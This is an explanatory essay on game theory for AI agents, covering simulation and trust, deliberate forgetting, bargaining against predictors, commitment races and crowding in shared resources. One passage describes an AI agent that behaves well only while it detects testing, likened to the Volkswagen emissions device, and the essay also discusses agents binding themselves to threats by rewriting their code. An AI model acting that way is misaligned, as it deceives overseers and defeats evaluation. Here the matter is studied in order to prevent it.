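Both players can lose when cooperation depends on a secret that one of them can predict. Suppose two people can start a business that will earn each of them 100. The second partner will protect the profits with a four-letter password, which the first can then try to guess. A correct guess gives the first partner 200 and the second −10, while a wrong guess sends the first partner to jail, a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so guessing isn't worth the risk, and the two work together. But the first partner will steal the money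 if they can easily simulate the second's choice of password. The second partner expects this and refuses to join the business, so both lose the 100 they would have earned.

The results also depend on how much a simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that can use randomness nobody else can predict. A simulation then reveals how likely the robot is to cooperate but not what it will do. In the paper's trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. She will therefore trust a robot that cooperates slightly more than five times in six, and its owner has no reason to supply one that cooperates more often. But trusting such a robot is worth almost nothing to Alice on average, so she can't recover the $2,000 that the simulation costs. She walks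 out without simulating, and the owner loses the deal because the robot can be unpredictable.

That failure disappears if Alice can also trust the robot partially without the robot detecting it. Suppose that partial trust brings each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and costs Alice only $25,000 if it defects. She now switches from full to partial trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. That switch would cut the owner's expected payoff from about $29,000 to about $12,000, so the owner has a reason to supply a robot honest enough to be worth checking. Unpredictability can even help where privacy matters. In the password game, a thief gains nothing from a simulation that reveals only that the second partner picks at random.

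### Keeping both the memory and the trust

Bobble might keep its memory and still win Alice's trust through reputation, a contract or a design that she can check.

Suppose Bobble serves one customer after another, and all later customers walk away once it has stolen from anyone. If each customer is followed by another with probability *d*, honest dealing is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, or 2/(1 − *d*). Stealing is worth 3 and ends the business. Honest dealing is therefore at least as good as stealing if *d* is at least one third. This holds only if customers find out about thefts and Bobble never knows that a customer is the last. If it knew, it would rob that customer, who would foresee this and walk away. The customer before would then in effect be the last, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier customer, back to the first.

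Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. Reputation can support threats as well as honesty. In one of their examples, a gang extorts a different business every day and kills any owner who offers too little. The gang gains from killing because later owners remember it and offer more. If all the owners publicly forgot the past, there would be an equilibrium in which the gang accepted small offers. An owner who forgot alone would gain nothing, because the gang would still want to maintain its reputation among the others.

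A contract would solve Alice's problem if it penalized Bobble by more than 1 for taking her money, since Bobble would then get less from theft than the 2 it gets from honest work. An enforceable contract would also get the driver home. But contracts are costly to enforce and can't cover every case. A court would also have trouble telling whether an AI had really malfunctioned or had pretended to in order to steal.

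Alice could instead inspect Bobble's program and confirm that it never takes the money. The program would then be a commitment, and a player who can commit doesn't lose by gaining new policies. For this to work, she must understand the code and know that the bot she deals with is running it. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code, or change the code after sharing it. A *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a computer that can prove to outsiders what program it is running, addresses the second problem. Such systems aren't perfectly secure, since researchers have extracted secrets from them by observing timing and patterns of memory access.

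Even a perfect commitment may do little for Alice. With both memory and the power to commit, Bobble could adopt a program that always cooperates in the trial and then takes the money with a probability just below 1 − ε. Alice would expect slightly more than ε and would sign up, and Bobble would get almost 3 − ε. With ε = 0.01, it would take the money nearly 99% of the time. Like the robot that cooperates five times in six, Bobble would cooperate only as often as it had to. Alice would get her full payoff of 1 if the program couldn't randomise, or if the bot couldn't remember the trial.

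### Agents that forget on purpose

Schlegel and Sun describe forgetting as a substitute for commitment. One of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, involves no dishonesty. A customer visits a shop on two days and wants at most one item each day. The most the customer would pay for an item is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who doesn't recognise returning customers charges 0.5 each day. Half of all customers buy on both days, so the average revenue per customer over the two days is 0.5.

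A shopkeeper with a good memory will raise the price for anyone who bought on the first day. Customers know this, so some of them wait. In equilibrium, the price on the first day is 0.3. On the second day, it is 0.6 for customers who bought on the first day and 0.3 for those who didn't. Only the 40% of customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy on the first day, and they pay 0.9 over the two days. Another 30% wait and pay 0.3 on the second day. The average revenue per customer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the shopkeeper's value of recall is 0.9. Publicly fixing the price at 0.5 for both days would earn the shopkeeper as much as forgetting would.

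People can't forget at will, but designers can build AI agents that forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to do so, including testing. In the 2015 emissions scandal, software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected when the car was being tested. An AI agent that could tell a simulation from the real world might likewise behave well only until its release, as Bobble does in the trial once it has a memory. To prevent this, the agent must be unable to tell the two apart and must also forget whether it has already acted in a simulation.

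The other reasons concern private information. People who want to find out whether they can donate blood might refuse to tell a medical AI their HIV status unless it deletes what it learns about those it turns down. An inventor may have to reveal an idea to get funding and risk the investor stealing it. An AI agent could evaluate the idea for the investor and forget it if there is no deal.

A designer would also want to predict what a forgetful agent will do, which is easy for Bobble but hard in general. When Tewolde and colleagues tried to solve 61 such problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan failed on all but the tiny ones. Faster methods found plans that meet the CDT standard described in the first section, but those plans aren't always the best.

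Berker and colleagues don't recommend forgetfulness in general. They leave open which games make memory harmful, and suggest games with simulation as a natural place to look.

Forgetting wins trust only if other people can confirm it, and a program could keep a hidden copy of anything it claims to have deleted. Schlegel and Sun would use trusted execution environments to rule this out. Recent work suggests that this will be difficult for AI agents that run for weeks and store their experience in several forms, such as transcripts, summaries and long-term notes. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), an agent told to forget something appeared to have done so when researchers probed it once, but when they probed it in six ways, they recovered the information every time. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents, finds that methods for protecting an agent's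 lasting memory are much less mature than those for protecting a single run of a model. Even if the deletion worked, Bobble might infer from the size of Alice's account that the trial was over.

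## Players who adapt and opponents who do not

Alice can trust the forgetful Bobble because it cannot adjust its behaviour to the situation. The same inability can help a player take more than a fair share if the opponent can adjust and everyone knows it.

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies two players who play the same game repeatedly. One has to use a simple machine, and the other can use any strategy, however complicated. In some games, the player with the machine can "blackmail" the other.

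The machines are *finite automata*, which have a limited number of internal states and are in one of them at any time. The current state determines the machine's move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. The machine has no other memory. For example, a machine that copies the opponent's last move needs two states, one for each move it might copy.

### Learning the machine

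Suppose two drivers play chicken every day. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* assigns each driver 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −2 and the other gets 1. Each driver cares about the average payoff over infinitely many days.

A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Nobody has one in a single round of chicken, because swerving is better against a driver who goes straight and worse against one who swerves. But in the repeated game against a machine, the unlimited player has one. It experiments until it works out which machine it faces, then plays the best response to that machine. The experiments may cause crashes, but the player experiments less often as the game goes on, so the crashes have no effect on an average over infinitely many days.

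This requires that no experiment does permanent damage. Imagine one machine that goes straight forever if the unlimited player swerves on the first day, and another that goes straight forever if the unlimited player doesn't. Whatever the unlimited player does on the first day, the other move would have been better against one of the two machines, so it has no dominant strategy. Gilboa and Samet exclude such machines by allowing only *connected* ones. The unlimited player can move a connected machine from any state to any other through some sequence of moves, so every mistake is reversible.

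Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call the excluded machines "vengeful". To include these machines, they give the unlimited player a grace period for learning. After that, its strategy only has to do as well as other strategies that made the same moves during the grace period. They prove that such a strategy exists against every finite automaton, connected or not.

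### Choosing a machine to be learned

The limited player knows that its opponent will learn its machine and respond to it, so it can choose a machine whose best response benefits the limited player. In chicken, the obvious choice is a machine with a single state that always goes straight. After some crashes, the unlimited player learns this and swerves every day, getting −2 while the limited player gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. The limited player is effectively a leader, but it doesn't have to announce its commitment because its opponent will learn it from play.

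More elaborate machines can win concessions in games where always playing the same action wouldn't work. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player either cooperates or defects. With Fortnow and Whang's payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A machine that always defects would win no concessions, because the best response is to defect too.

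Suppose the limited player instead chooses a machine with a cycle of five rounds. It defects in the first three and cooperates in the last two. During the first three, it moves on only when the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects in either of the last two, the machine goes into a sixth state, in which it defects until the opponent has cooperated once, and then starts the cycle again. The unlimited player's main options are:

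- Defect every round, for an average of 1.
- Cooperate every round, for payoffs of 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, an average of 1.2.
- Cooperate until the last round of the cycle and then defect, for payoffs of 0, 0, 0, 3 and 4, followed by a 0 to get out of the sixth state. The average is about 1.17.

The more capable player's best response is to cooperate every round. The limited player then gets 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.6, while its opponent averages 1.2. If both had always cooperated, each would have averaged 3. With longer cycles, the limited player can average almost 3.67 and leave its opponent with barely more than 1.

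The ability to learn harms its owner in repeated chicken if players avoid any strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse, which is also the assumption behind the chair's paradox. This assumption rules out going straight every day for a player who can learn, because doing so is no better than learning against a machine that swerves and disastrous against one that doesn't. Without the assumption, there is still an equilibrium in which the unlimited player goes straight every day and the limited player's machine always swerves, so by the best-case rule the ability to learn does not harm its owner.

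### How long the learning takes

An average over infinitely many rounds does not reflect the payoff a player loses while learning. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has made a particular sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. The best response is to enter the combination and then defect every round for a payoff of 4 each time. But for any learning strategy and any length of combination, some combination will take the strategy a long time to find. A 20-move combination requires a machine with only 21 states, yet the learner may play about a million rounds before finding it, getting at most 1 in each.

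In a contest of realistic length, the unlimited player might therefore never reach its best response. This is less of a problem for a blackmailer, who wants the opponent to learn the machine quickly and can choose an easy one, such as the machine that always goes straight.

Learning can also fail completely if the opponent uses an ordinary computer program instead of a finite automaton. Fortnow and Whang prove that in the prisoner's dilemma, some fast program has a best response, but no computable strategy comes within 0.99 points per round of that response's payoff, however long the grace period.

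### The same weakness in a zero-sum game

In matching pennies, the result is the opposite. Gilboa and Samet show that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player has a strategy that drives the other player's long-run payoff down to its security level, whichever finite automaton the other player chooses. Here the security level is the payoff a player can guarantee without randomising from round to round. In matching pennies it is −1, which means losing every round. Choosing the automaton at random doesn't help in the long run, because the opponent will learn which one it faces.

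Fortnow and Whang attribute the difference to whether the machine can reward and punish its opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can get 4 when the machine cooperates but only 1 when it defects, so the machine can do both. In matching pennies, it can do neither, because an opponent who knows the next move wins 1 whether it is heads or tails. Learning is also easier in matching pennies. The number of rounds it takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, whereas with the combination lock it grows exponentially.

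In both games, the unlimited player does what is best for itself. In chicken it swerves, as the predictable player hoped, but in matching pennies it can gain only by taking the predictable player's money.

Even so, a moderate advantage in size may help very little. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) studies how much larger one player's machine must be to bring a gain in a zero-sum game. Both players must use machines, which they may choose at random before play begins. If the larger machine's size is a polynomial function of the smaller one's, such as its cube, the advantage disappears as both machines grow, and the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, which is 0 in matching pennies.

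The owner of the smaller machine can achieve this by tossing a coin beforehand. If the machine has 100 states, its owner tosses the coin 100 times and builds the machine to repeat the results forever. The pattern is regular, but the larger machine can record it only in its own current state. A machine with a million states, the cube of 100, can store about 20 coin tosses, because 2²⁰ is about a million, so it still has to guess most of the results. As the machines get bigger, the share of the pattern that the larger one can store shrinks towards zero.

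To gain the full advantage, the larger machine must be able to identify every possible opponent. Ben-Porath constructs such a machine, using up to *n* states for each possible *n*-state opponent. In matching pennies, there are about 10²³ ways to build a ten-state machine, so the construction could need up to about 10²⁴ states.

*Growth of Strategy Sets* has a similar result about memory. A player that remembers only the most recent rounds can guarantee the same payoff as in a single round, even against an opponent with a perfect memory. The number of rounds it must remember only has to grow with the logarithm of the number played, so going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the number it must remember.

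### A demand for nine

A less capable opponent can exploit a perfect predictor in a single round, because the predictor doesn't need to learn how the opponent plays. Vladimir Slepnev described such a game on the forum LessWrong in 2011, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein discussed it in a 2015 paper on decision theory. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a person, and the other is an AI agent that can simulate the person perfectly.

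The person can't simulate the agent, but she has heard that it is an excellent predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this, and its best response will be to write 1. So she writes 9 and gets 9. (She doesn't write 10, because then nothing the agent writes would earn it anything, and it would have no reason to write 0.)

If neither player could predict the other, any two numbers that add up to 10 would be an equilibrium, and the agent might get anything from 0 to 10. Once the person knows that the agent can predict her, she can limit it to 1. The agent is in the same position as the bottling firm that can see its rival's plant. If the person hadn't known about the agent's ability, she might have written 5, and the agent would have written 5 too.

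The person is predicting too, since she correctly foresees that the agent will write 1, but she needs only one general fact about the agent to do this and can settle on her number without examining anything else. She has the advantage because the agent's number depends on hers, which she chooses regardless of what the agent would like to write. A piece of paper with "9" printed on it would have the same advantage.

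An agent that acts on its predictions can be exploited even if they are only slightly better than chance. Suppose the players share 3 dollars and each asks for either 1 or 2. The agent asks for 2 if it expects the person to ask for 1, and for 1 if it expects her to ask for 2. If she asks for 1, she is sure to get it. If she asks for 2, she gets 2 when the agent predicts correctly and nothing when it doesn't. If the agent is right with probability *p*, asking for 2 gets her 2*p* dollars on average, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above one half.

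Wei Dai's earlier "smart losers" argument applies similar reasoning to evolution. Suppose others can observe only some of a person's dealings, and only intelligent people can tell in advance which will stay private. Intelligent people will cheat in private. Everyone else knows this and refuses to cooperate with them, so a reputation for intelligence hurts its owner, much as a known memory hurts Bobble. One critic asked why people hadn't evolved to hide their intelligence. Dai answered that in a small tribe full of gossip, hiding it would have meant acting stupid nearly all the time and giving up most of its benefits.

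### Choosing a rule before making the prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, answered Dai that sufficiently intelligent players would foresee the distrust and decide to cooperate in private as well. Dai objected that this wouldn't last under evolution, since a mutant that went back to cheating in private would do better than the rest and spread. Evolution selects for whatever works in the next encounter, but a designer or an agent that can rewrite itself doesn't have to.

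In the demand game, the corresponding advice is that the agent should choose a rule beforehand that assigns an answer to every number the person might write, rather than pick the best response to each prediction. If its rule is to write 5 whatever it predicts, a person who knows the rule can do no better than write 5. *Updateless decision theory*, which Dai developed, generalises this advice. Under this theory, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even when the policy requires an act that now looks bad.

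In *Rule Rationality*, the economists Heller and Winter (2013) study a related kind of rule, a rule of thumb that treats several different games alike. They examine its strategic advantages when an opponent may observe that a player follows it.

Choosing a rule in advance protects the agent only from people who would react to the rule. If the agent can publicly choose its rule before the person chooses her number, it is a leader, and its ability to predict her does not hurt it. But in the original story, the agent already uses updateless decision theory and still writes 1, because the person never examines its rule. She would write 9 under any rule, and the best rule against someone who is certain to write 9 is one that answers 9 with 1.

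The advice also doesn't specify which rule to choose. If a person will react to whatever rule the agent adopts, the agent does better by insisting on 9 than on 5, because she will write 1. The person then has the problem that the agent had before.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that neither gives in to greedy demands nor makes them. The agent first decides what a fair split would be, say 5 each. It always accepts a demand for 5 or less. If the other player demands more, the agent accepts with a probability just low enough to make the demand unprofitable. For a demand of *d*, that is any probability below 5/*d*, because

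*d* × (5/*d*) = 5.

The table shows what happens at the limit. The actual probabilities, and the two players' payoffs, would be slightly lower.

| Demand | Probability of accepting | Demander expects | Agent expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 0.714 | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 0.556 | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

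If the agent accepts a demand for $9 of the $10 with probability 0.55, the demander expects 9 × 0.55 = $4.95, a little less than the $5 from a fair demand. The agent expects $0.55, so together they lose $4.50 on average. But a demander who understands the rule will ask for $5, and then they lose nothing.

Refusing every demand above 5 would also deter greed, but the randomised rule is gentler when deterrence fails. Someone who asks for 6 because they honestly believe it is fair still gets a deal five times in six. If the agent accepts larger demands with a probability further below the limit, greedier demanders also lose more.

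The agent can refuse less often when refusal greatly harms the other side. Take a version of chicken in which a crash gives each driver −100, a driver who swerves alone gets −1, and one who goes straight alone gets 5. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 2. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, which is worse than the coin toss. The other driver expects −3.97, compared with −1 from always swerving and −100 from never swerving.

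An agent might abandon the rule because, once the other player has demanded 9, accepting for certain is worth 1 and following the rule is worth about 0.55. The rule is a threat the agent would rather not carry out, so it works only if the agent has committed to it in advance. The other player must also be able to check the probability, which is hard to do from a single acceptance or refusal. An agent with readable code could demonstrate the probability more easily than a person could.

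Whether the rule pays depends on how many opponents adapt. Suppose a fraction *f* of the people the agent meets write 9 regardless, and the rest find out its policy and respond to it. If the agent always gives in, everybody demands 9 and it gets 1 from each. If it follows the randomised rule, it gets about 0.56 from the stubborn people and 5 from the others, an average of

0.56*f* + 5(1 − *f*).

This is more than 1 as long as *f* is below 90%. If the agent refused every demand above 5, it would get nothing from the stubborn people, and *f* would have to be below 80%. So the rule can be worth following even when most opponents are stubborn. If almost all of them are, the agent does better by giving in.

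### Racing to commit

The agent has to adopt its rule before it predicts what the other player will do. If it predicts a 9 before adopting the rule, giving in is already its best option. The other player has the same reason to adopt a rule early.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how the present choice came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

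Being first in this race depends on the order in which each agent thinks and learns about the others, not on clock time. An agent loses bargaining power as soon as it learns of a commitment it would rather accommodate than fight, so it can fall behind by thinking about its opponent too soon. The perfect predictor is the extreme case, since it knows the other player's choice before making any decision of its own.

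An agent also has a reason to wait, though, because if it commits early, it knows little and may commit to something foolish. Two agents may also commit without knowing about each other. In the demand game, two agents that have each vowed to write 9 get nothing. Kokotajlo compares this to two drivers in chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

He considers several reasons for thinking advanced AI systems would avoid this. One is that they might be too intelligent to make such commitments, since even a human can foresee the bad outcome. But agents are under pressure to commit before they have thought matters through, so an agent might be much less wise when it makes a commitment than when it has to carry it out. All the agents would gain if everyone spent longer learning before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

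Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at making commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he notes how badly that could have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. A software agent could bind itself by changing its code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and he says he is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he argues that the stakes justify more work on it.

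### When the players disagree about what is fair

In a commitment race, an agent that follows the randomised rule takes away the reward for committing to a greedy demand. But the rule relies on an idea of what is fair, and two well-meaning agents may have different ideas. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One regards any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully.

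The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can easily differ. Suppose two observatories have to divide ten hours on a telescope, and neither gets any time until they agree. The first can use all ten hours, but the second has work for only five. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each observatory gets five hours (5 × 5 = 25, while 6 × 4 = 24). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the first observatory gets about 6.67 hours and the second about 3.33.

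If the first observatory insists on 6.67 hours and the second insists on 5, neither gets any observing time. The randomised rule does much better. If the first demands 6.67 hours, the second accepts with a probability just below 5/6.67, or three quarters. On average, the first gets almost 5 hours and the second gets about 2.5, so they waste about a quarter of the available time. If the second instead demands 5 hours, the first accepts with a probability just below two thirds, and they waste about a third of the available time.

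A harder problem is that agents may choose their standards of fairness strategically. The rule lets an agent limit what others can gain by demanding more than the agent considers fair for them. An agent that believed, sincerely or out of self-interest, that it deserved 9 of the 10 dollars would follow the same rule and accept an even split less than one time in five. Others would then have a reason to offer it 9, provided they adapt. Agents could therefore race to commit to self-serving standards instead of demands. The rule does nothing to prevent this, so it needs a widely shared standard, or at least enough agents that resist extreme ones.

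### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an apparently committed opponent. If nobody rewarded greedy commitments, he argues, nobody would gain by making them. Dai, who began thinking about the problem in 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He points out that Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, and that nobody knows how to turn this into a general decision theory. Dai thinks the answer may be a messy mixture of racing and cooperating, with every agent trying to be as clever about it as it can.

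Dai's argument is stronger. Yudkowsky's rule deters players who respond to incentives, but a player who has already committed to demanding 9, in the hope that most others will give in, can no longer respond to them. The commitment may have been a reasonable gamble when the player made it, even though it leads to a damaging clash with the agent it meets. The same problem arose in the original demand game, where the person had settled on her number without looking at the agent's rule.

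*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post of 12 April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist pressure from other agents by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. In a note of 13 April, the author wrote that this solution depends on both parties being able to think clearly about what to commit to, and a note of 16 April described a potentially fatal flaw. If both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method may still keep that overlap from escalating into disaster.

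Refusing to simulate others may not be enough, because influence doesn't require a detailed simulation. The person in the demand game can't simulate the agent, but she knows the one thing about it that matters. A complicated agent may rely on a few simple principles that a much simpler opponent can guess. The complicated agent also has to avoid concluding, by equally simple reasoning, that its opponents have probably committed to something.

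Another proposal is to require a delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. During the delay, each side would see the others' announcements and could withdraw its own commitment, possibly on the condition that they withdrew theirs. This might prevent two drivers in a game of chicken from throwing out their steering wheels at the same moment. But the sides can then compete to be the last to withdraw, and the delay doesn't bind agents that never agreed to it.

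More recently, researchers have looked for ways to make clashes less damaging without settling who is right. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI systems, published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents interact that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however they would have bargained. In the demand game, two agents might agree that each will get 1 dollar instead of nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. They can agree to this without agreeing on what is fair, because it leaves neither worse off in any outcome.

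Reducing the harm from a clash also makes a greedy demand less risky. An agent that would have written 5 to avoid getting nothing might now write 9. The arrangement is therefore safe only if both agents keep choosing their numbers as if a clash would leave them with nothing, and each needs some assurance that the other will do so. This is also a commitment, but neither agent has to make it before the other does.

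Researchers also disagree about how far the choice of a bargaining strategy can be left to later, more capable AI systems, which might understand the problem better than people do. But being good at tasks that involve no opponent doesn't guarantee good judgement about commitments, and an early system might bind itself before it had thought enough. Its designers might also fix its strategy unintentionally, by training it to give the best response to whatever it sees.

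## Groups of AI agents sharing a scarce resource

The argument that a new ability cannot hurt applies when one agent improves while the others keep the abilities they had. Often many agents improve at once, for example when a new road opens or a developer updates software that thousands of people use. The whole group can then end up worse off even if no member would lose by improving alone, as a well-known traffic example shows.

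### A new road that slows everyone down

The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the problem in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city through either a northern or a southern village. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and second on the southern. In equilibrium, half the drivers take each route, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

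Then a link opens from the northern village to the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes a wide road takes. Every driver therefore does best to take both narrow roads, whatever the others do, and everyone's trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

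Suppose instead that the link requires a permit and *k* drivers have one. These drivers take both narrow roads, and the others split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 + *k*/2 drivers, so a trip takes 40 + *k*/100 minutes with a permit and 65 + *k*/200 minutes without one.

| Drivers with a permit | Minutes with a permit | Minutes without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 |
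| 1 | 40 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – |

A permit always helps the driver who gets it, saving 25 minutes if nobody else has one and 5 minutes if everybody else does. But each permit slightly lengthens everybody else's trip, and once more than 2,500 drivers have one, even the permit holders are slower than they were before the link opened.

The first permit helps its owner even if all the other drivers know about it, because one extra car among 4,000 gives them almost nothing to respond to.

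The same figures apply if the link is open to everyone but missing from most maps. If a navigation app shows the link to its 3,000 customers, their trips lengthen from 65 minutes to 70. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) describes this as the informational Braess paradox, in which people who learn of more options can end up worse off in equilibrium. No customer would gain by ignoring the app, because the 1,000 drivers who don't know about the link take 80 minutes. The customers lose because each chooses separately. If the app assigned their routes, it could send half of them along each old route, and everyone would arrive in 65 minutes.

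### Seven small models and one resource

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a related problem about a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. If everyone believes the same forecast, it will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies this problem in AI agents that share a resource such as a charging station or a radio channel. In each round, seven agents decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve between one and six of them. If the resource can serve all the agents that try, each of them gains a point and each of the others loses one. If too many try, the resource overloads, and those that tried each lose a point while the others each gain one.

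Each agent contains a small language model with 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. The model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Outside code converts this into a probability *f* that demand will fit within capacity. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*),

where *p* is its disposition. An agent with *p* = 1 follows its forecast, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

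| Level | What the agents are like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, each trying at random at a fixed rate |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to past scores |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | As in level 4, but agents also sense each other and form groups |

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and ran the others 20 times for 500 rounds at each capacity. When capacity was scarce, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. When capacity was plentiful, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded the resource. The curves for all five levels crossed at a capacity of roughly half the number of agents.

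Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce, by about 12 percentage points in one test, but increased it when capacity was plentiful. The agents in level 5 usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither, whereas in level 2 all seven could move together. Johnson attributes the reversal to whether the groups fit within the capacity.

At level 5 with a capacity of 1, the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time.

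### A coin tuned to the capacity

The comparison favours the simplest agents. Their fixed rate is the capacity divided by the number of agents, so average demand matches capacity. Setting this rate requires knowing both numbers. The agents at the other levels never learn the capacity, although the outside code uses it to interpret their forecasts.

Comparing two groups of seven coin-tossers shows how much this matters. One group uses level 1's tuned rate, and the other tries half the time regardless of capacity.

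| Capacity | Overload with the tuned rate | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

At a capacity of 1, the fair coin does slightly worse than Johnson's most sophisticated agents. The two columns also change order between capacities of 3 and 4, where Johnson's curves cross. Johnson reports that average demand in level 5 stays around 3 or 4 even when the capacity is higher, as it does with fair coins. Much of the crossover may therefore come from comparing a tuned rate with an untuned one. The low overload at high capacity is only a partial success, because a resource that could serve six agents often serves only three or four.

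The 84.2% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because holding back during an overload counts as a win and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. At least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must come from rounds in which the winner rightly held back and got nothing. Levels 4 and 5 also start with some agents that tend to do the opposite of their forecasts, which is odd to count as sophistication because these agents try hardest when they should expect an overload.

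Johnson argues that small devices would in practice run models of this size, which is a fair reason to study them. But the models only continue a list of numbers, and outside code makes the decisions. The five levels differ in diversity, learning and grouping, not in how capable the models are, and each change affects the whole group. The experiment therefore doesn't show how one agent would do if it alone improved.

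### Larger commercial models

In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested commercial models that make their own decisions. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, while smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by tossing a fair coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

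The coin is a demanding benchmark, because Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own scores, not to prevent overloads. If all four randomise at the same rate *p*, that rate is an equilibrium when trying and holding back are equally likely to win:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³.

The left side is the probability that at most one of the other three tries, and the right side is the probability that all three do. The solution is about 0.65, which overloads the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models behaved much like selfish agents with perfect strategy, while the larger ones overloaded the resource even more.

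This is weak evidence that larger models do worse. Mori and Johnson point out that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts and the method of adding randomness. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of 1, overload ranged from 25% with a cautious personality to 89% with an optimistic one, while the gap between larger and smaller models was only about 19 percentage points.

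Mori and Johnson suspect that capable models overload the resource because they reason alike. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and their decisions have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With seven agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of total demand is four times as high as with independent decisions, so extreme demand is much more common. But in the groups with a shared personality, the agents' decisions were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Most of these groups overloaded the resource because their members all tried to use it too often, rather than because they switched at the same time.

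### When everyone has the same good information

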